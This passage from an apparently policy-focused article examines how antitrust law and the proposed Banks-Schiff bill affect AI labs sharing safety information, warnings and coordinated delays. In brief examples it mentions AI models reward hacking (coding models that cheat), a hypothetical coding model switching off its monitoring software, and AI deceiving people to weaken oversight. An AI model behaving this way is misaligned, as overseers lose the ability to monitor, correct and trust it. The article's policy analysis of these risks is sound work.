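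The other example comes from OpenAI's Charter, which contains perhaps the most generous promise of help any lab has made to a rival. OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The decision to stop competing might be unilateral, in which case the Sherman Act's ban on agreements wouldn't cover it. But assistance would presumably require the other company's consent, so the two together could amount to an illegal agreement.

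OpenAI may never have to decide how much of its research to hand over under its Charter's promise to assist a rival project, even if the promise stays on its website. The Charter doesn't define which projects qualify, and people could disagree widely about whether a project meets its typical trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Companies can seek legal reassurance, but Just Security argues that the available processes are too slow or too formal for urgent work. The Justice Department can review a proposed collaboration, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion, but either may take months. The law that protected SEMATECH and other research consortia works best for formal ventures, and Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between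 competitors without replacing them.

Public safety is also a weak antitrust defence, according to Just Security, because courts applying the rule of reason focus mainly on competition. This creates a problem for labs that want to delay access to a dangerous model. Suppose three labs finish similar models in January. Two restrict theirs to trusted customers for six months, and the third sells to everyone after one month. A foreign developer can start copying the third model in February, so the other two lose five months of sales for little benefit. If all three waited six months, copying could not start until July, but they would need an agreement to be confident that nobody would sell early.

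Under that agreement, customers would wait longer for a better model, possibly with less pressure on labs to lower prices in the meantime. Antitrust law exists to protect customers from such arrangements, and a lab that was behind schedule would have a motive to cite safety as a reason for everyone to wait.

The strongest evidence that the law discourages sharing is Meserole's testimony about distillation. All members would gain from stopping distillation, so commercial secrecy is not an obvious reason for them to avoid discussing it. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers in private meetings, but this is weaker evidence because blaming lawyers is also a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to share. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

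### What the Banks-Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July 2026 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced a bill to remove some of this legal risk. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
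- AI gives substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure or causes its operators to lose control of it.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
- AI improves itself or other AI without human help, creating a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
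- Somebody gains unauthorised access to AI, creating such a risk or benefiting one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. The notice would be confidential, so the public might never learn that labs had agreed to hold back a model.

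In court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. Any other purpose could be only an insubstantial part of what it did. A company receiving information would have to use it for security and have reasonable controls to limit other uses. The protection for exchanging information would not cover price fixing, dividing markets, boycotts or sharing information about prices and costs.

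Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) states that companies must give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits on AI. Labs could therefore exchange a warning immediately, which matters if they have only hours to respond to an attack.

Even when companies had acted honestly, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop an action likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a pause by the most careful labs might increase those risks by letting a careless lab take the lead.

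The bill's conditions on purpose are hard to apply to safety findings that also improve capabilities. Suppose a lab discovers that its coding model switches off the software that monitors it, and finds a training method that prevents this. The bill would protect the lab if it warned its competitors, because the danger is plainly a loss of oversight. Sharing the training method could qualify too. But if the method also makes the model better at coding, any competitor that uses it will get a more valuable product. A court might treat this as a harmless side effect, or decide that the competitor wanted the method largely for commercial reasons.

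Labs that failed this test would lose the certainty that the bill is supposed to provide, and ordinary antitrust rules would still determine whether they had broken the law. The bill would probably most clearly protect warnings about attacks and dangerous abilities, and labs already share these warnings through the Forum.

In the first section's invented example, such a law could change the lab's decision only about the fix that just stops cheating. Sharing that fix was worth a net $5 million to the lab. If its lawyers put the expected cost of legal trouble at $6 million, the lab would withhold the fix without an exemption and share it with an effective one. Sharing the fix that also improved coding would lose the lab a net $13 million even before legal costs, so the lab would withhold it either way.

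### From cyber law to the defence bill

Felstead and the bill's supporters cite an American precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyberattacks because of antitrust advice. The agencies said publicly that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of this kind, and in 2015 Congress put a similar protection into law. According to Just Security, the 2015 law may not have changed the legal rules much, but it made companies far more certain of what was legal.

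It also argues that new guidance from the agencies would help AI labs but would not be enough, because private plaintiffs could still sue and state laws would still apply. The website is not neutral, because the article's writers had drafted their own proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill and advised the senators' offices on it.

The older legal protections for sharing information about cyberattacks are now uncertain too. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* that 35 industry groups were urging Congress to renew them before a temporary extension ran out in December. If the protections lapse, a fall in sharing would support the argument that companies need them, while sharing at the same level would suggest that habit and mutual benefit matter more.

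The AI bill's progress is hard to follow. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records its introduction as a separate Senate bill. Republican Bob Latta, who leads the House effort with Democrat George Whitesides, also sent the House Rules Committee an amendment with similar definitions.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story from 15 September, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the exemption was now part of the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill, so legislators often add other measures to it to get them through. Two days later, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured the exemption earlier in the year. Neither story establishes that the exemption would be in the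 final law, and Bloomberg thought that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of 2026.

### Do the labs need an exemption?

In the same Bloomberg story, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He saw no need for an antitrust waiver and compared the work to cooperation between airlines. The other two companies had not responded to requests for comment, and Lehane did not say what the three were exchanging.

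His view is in tension with the labs' earlier requests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had for years called for government action in ways that suggested antitrust was an obstacle, according to Just Security. Google also welcomed the Banks-Schiff bill. Its vice president John Connell, quoted by Senator Jim Banks (2026), said the bill would give the industry clear rules for sharing information about threats and working together on standards and benchmarks.

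The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different activities. Existing law probably allows companies to discuss safety tests or warn each other about attacks, as Forum members already do. An agreement to slow development is legally much riskier. Lehane spoke three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly supported it. Lehane may have wanted to show that the companies could start working together without waiting for Congress.

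Officials have been more suspicious of agreements to slow down than of shared warnings. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term, "moat-digging," means protecting an established business from new competitors. Yet in April the administration had promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, according to Just Security.

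Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the companies' sincerity because they were asking for more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law at the same time. However, as a commissioner in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines on collaboration, and Felstead sees some chance that the agency will write new ones under his leadership.

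The suspicion is reasonable for joint delays, because a company with a large market share loses less from a slowdown than a startup that needs a better model to win customers. It is less convincing for an exchange of warnings, which helps keep a startup out only if the startup can't join. The Forum's narrow membership is therefore a problem, because a company outside it may learn about a dangerous flaw later than its larger competitors.

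In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether coordinated delays needed special protection or existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI, quoted by Senator Adam Schiff (2026), argues for an exemption because companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once the legal risk was gone. If labs then shared more warnings but no more training methods, outsiders would have good reason to think that the methods' commercial value, not the law, had kept labs from sharing them.

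### When a warning is enough

Anthropic and OpenAI's cryptography announcement of 5 December 2026 shows how much useful information two rivals can disclose while keeping their methods secret. Fear of misuse explains this secrecy better than competition between the two labs does. Each lab made its discovery separately, so neither had a simple lead over the other to protect. The methods could still give them an advantage over other AI companies, but criminals and hostile governments would have much more immediate uses for them.

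Organisations could start moving to the newer post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack worked, just as a user can install a security update without understanding the flaw it fixes. But a warning about a dangerous pathogen is less useful without details if health officials need them to recognise the pathogen, which was the argument for publishing the bird flu papers in full.

Bucknall and colleagues reached a related conclusion about rival states. They thought that ways of verifying what others do with AI, and shared protocols for handling it safely, might be suitable topics for cooperation. Such work can reduce danger without giving a rival much help in building a stronger model. Verification would also help companies that agreed to a joint delay. The Banks-Schiff bill would require them to notify the Justice Department of the delay, but it has no system for checking whether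 they kept to it.

Of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, a new jailbreak mainly poses the risk of misuse, which the Forum can reduce by telling only its members. A fix for reward hacking is hard to misuse, but it may help a particular rival and speed up the whole field. Sharing the fix only within the Forum would not prevent it from helping a rival, because the other members are a lab's main competitors.

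A warning without the method is also less useful for reward hacking than for cryptography. Labs already know that coding models cheat, and they have no finished standard to switch to. To act on the warning, they need to know how to train their models differently, but a lab that shared this would also improve its competitors' products.
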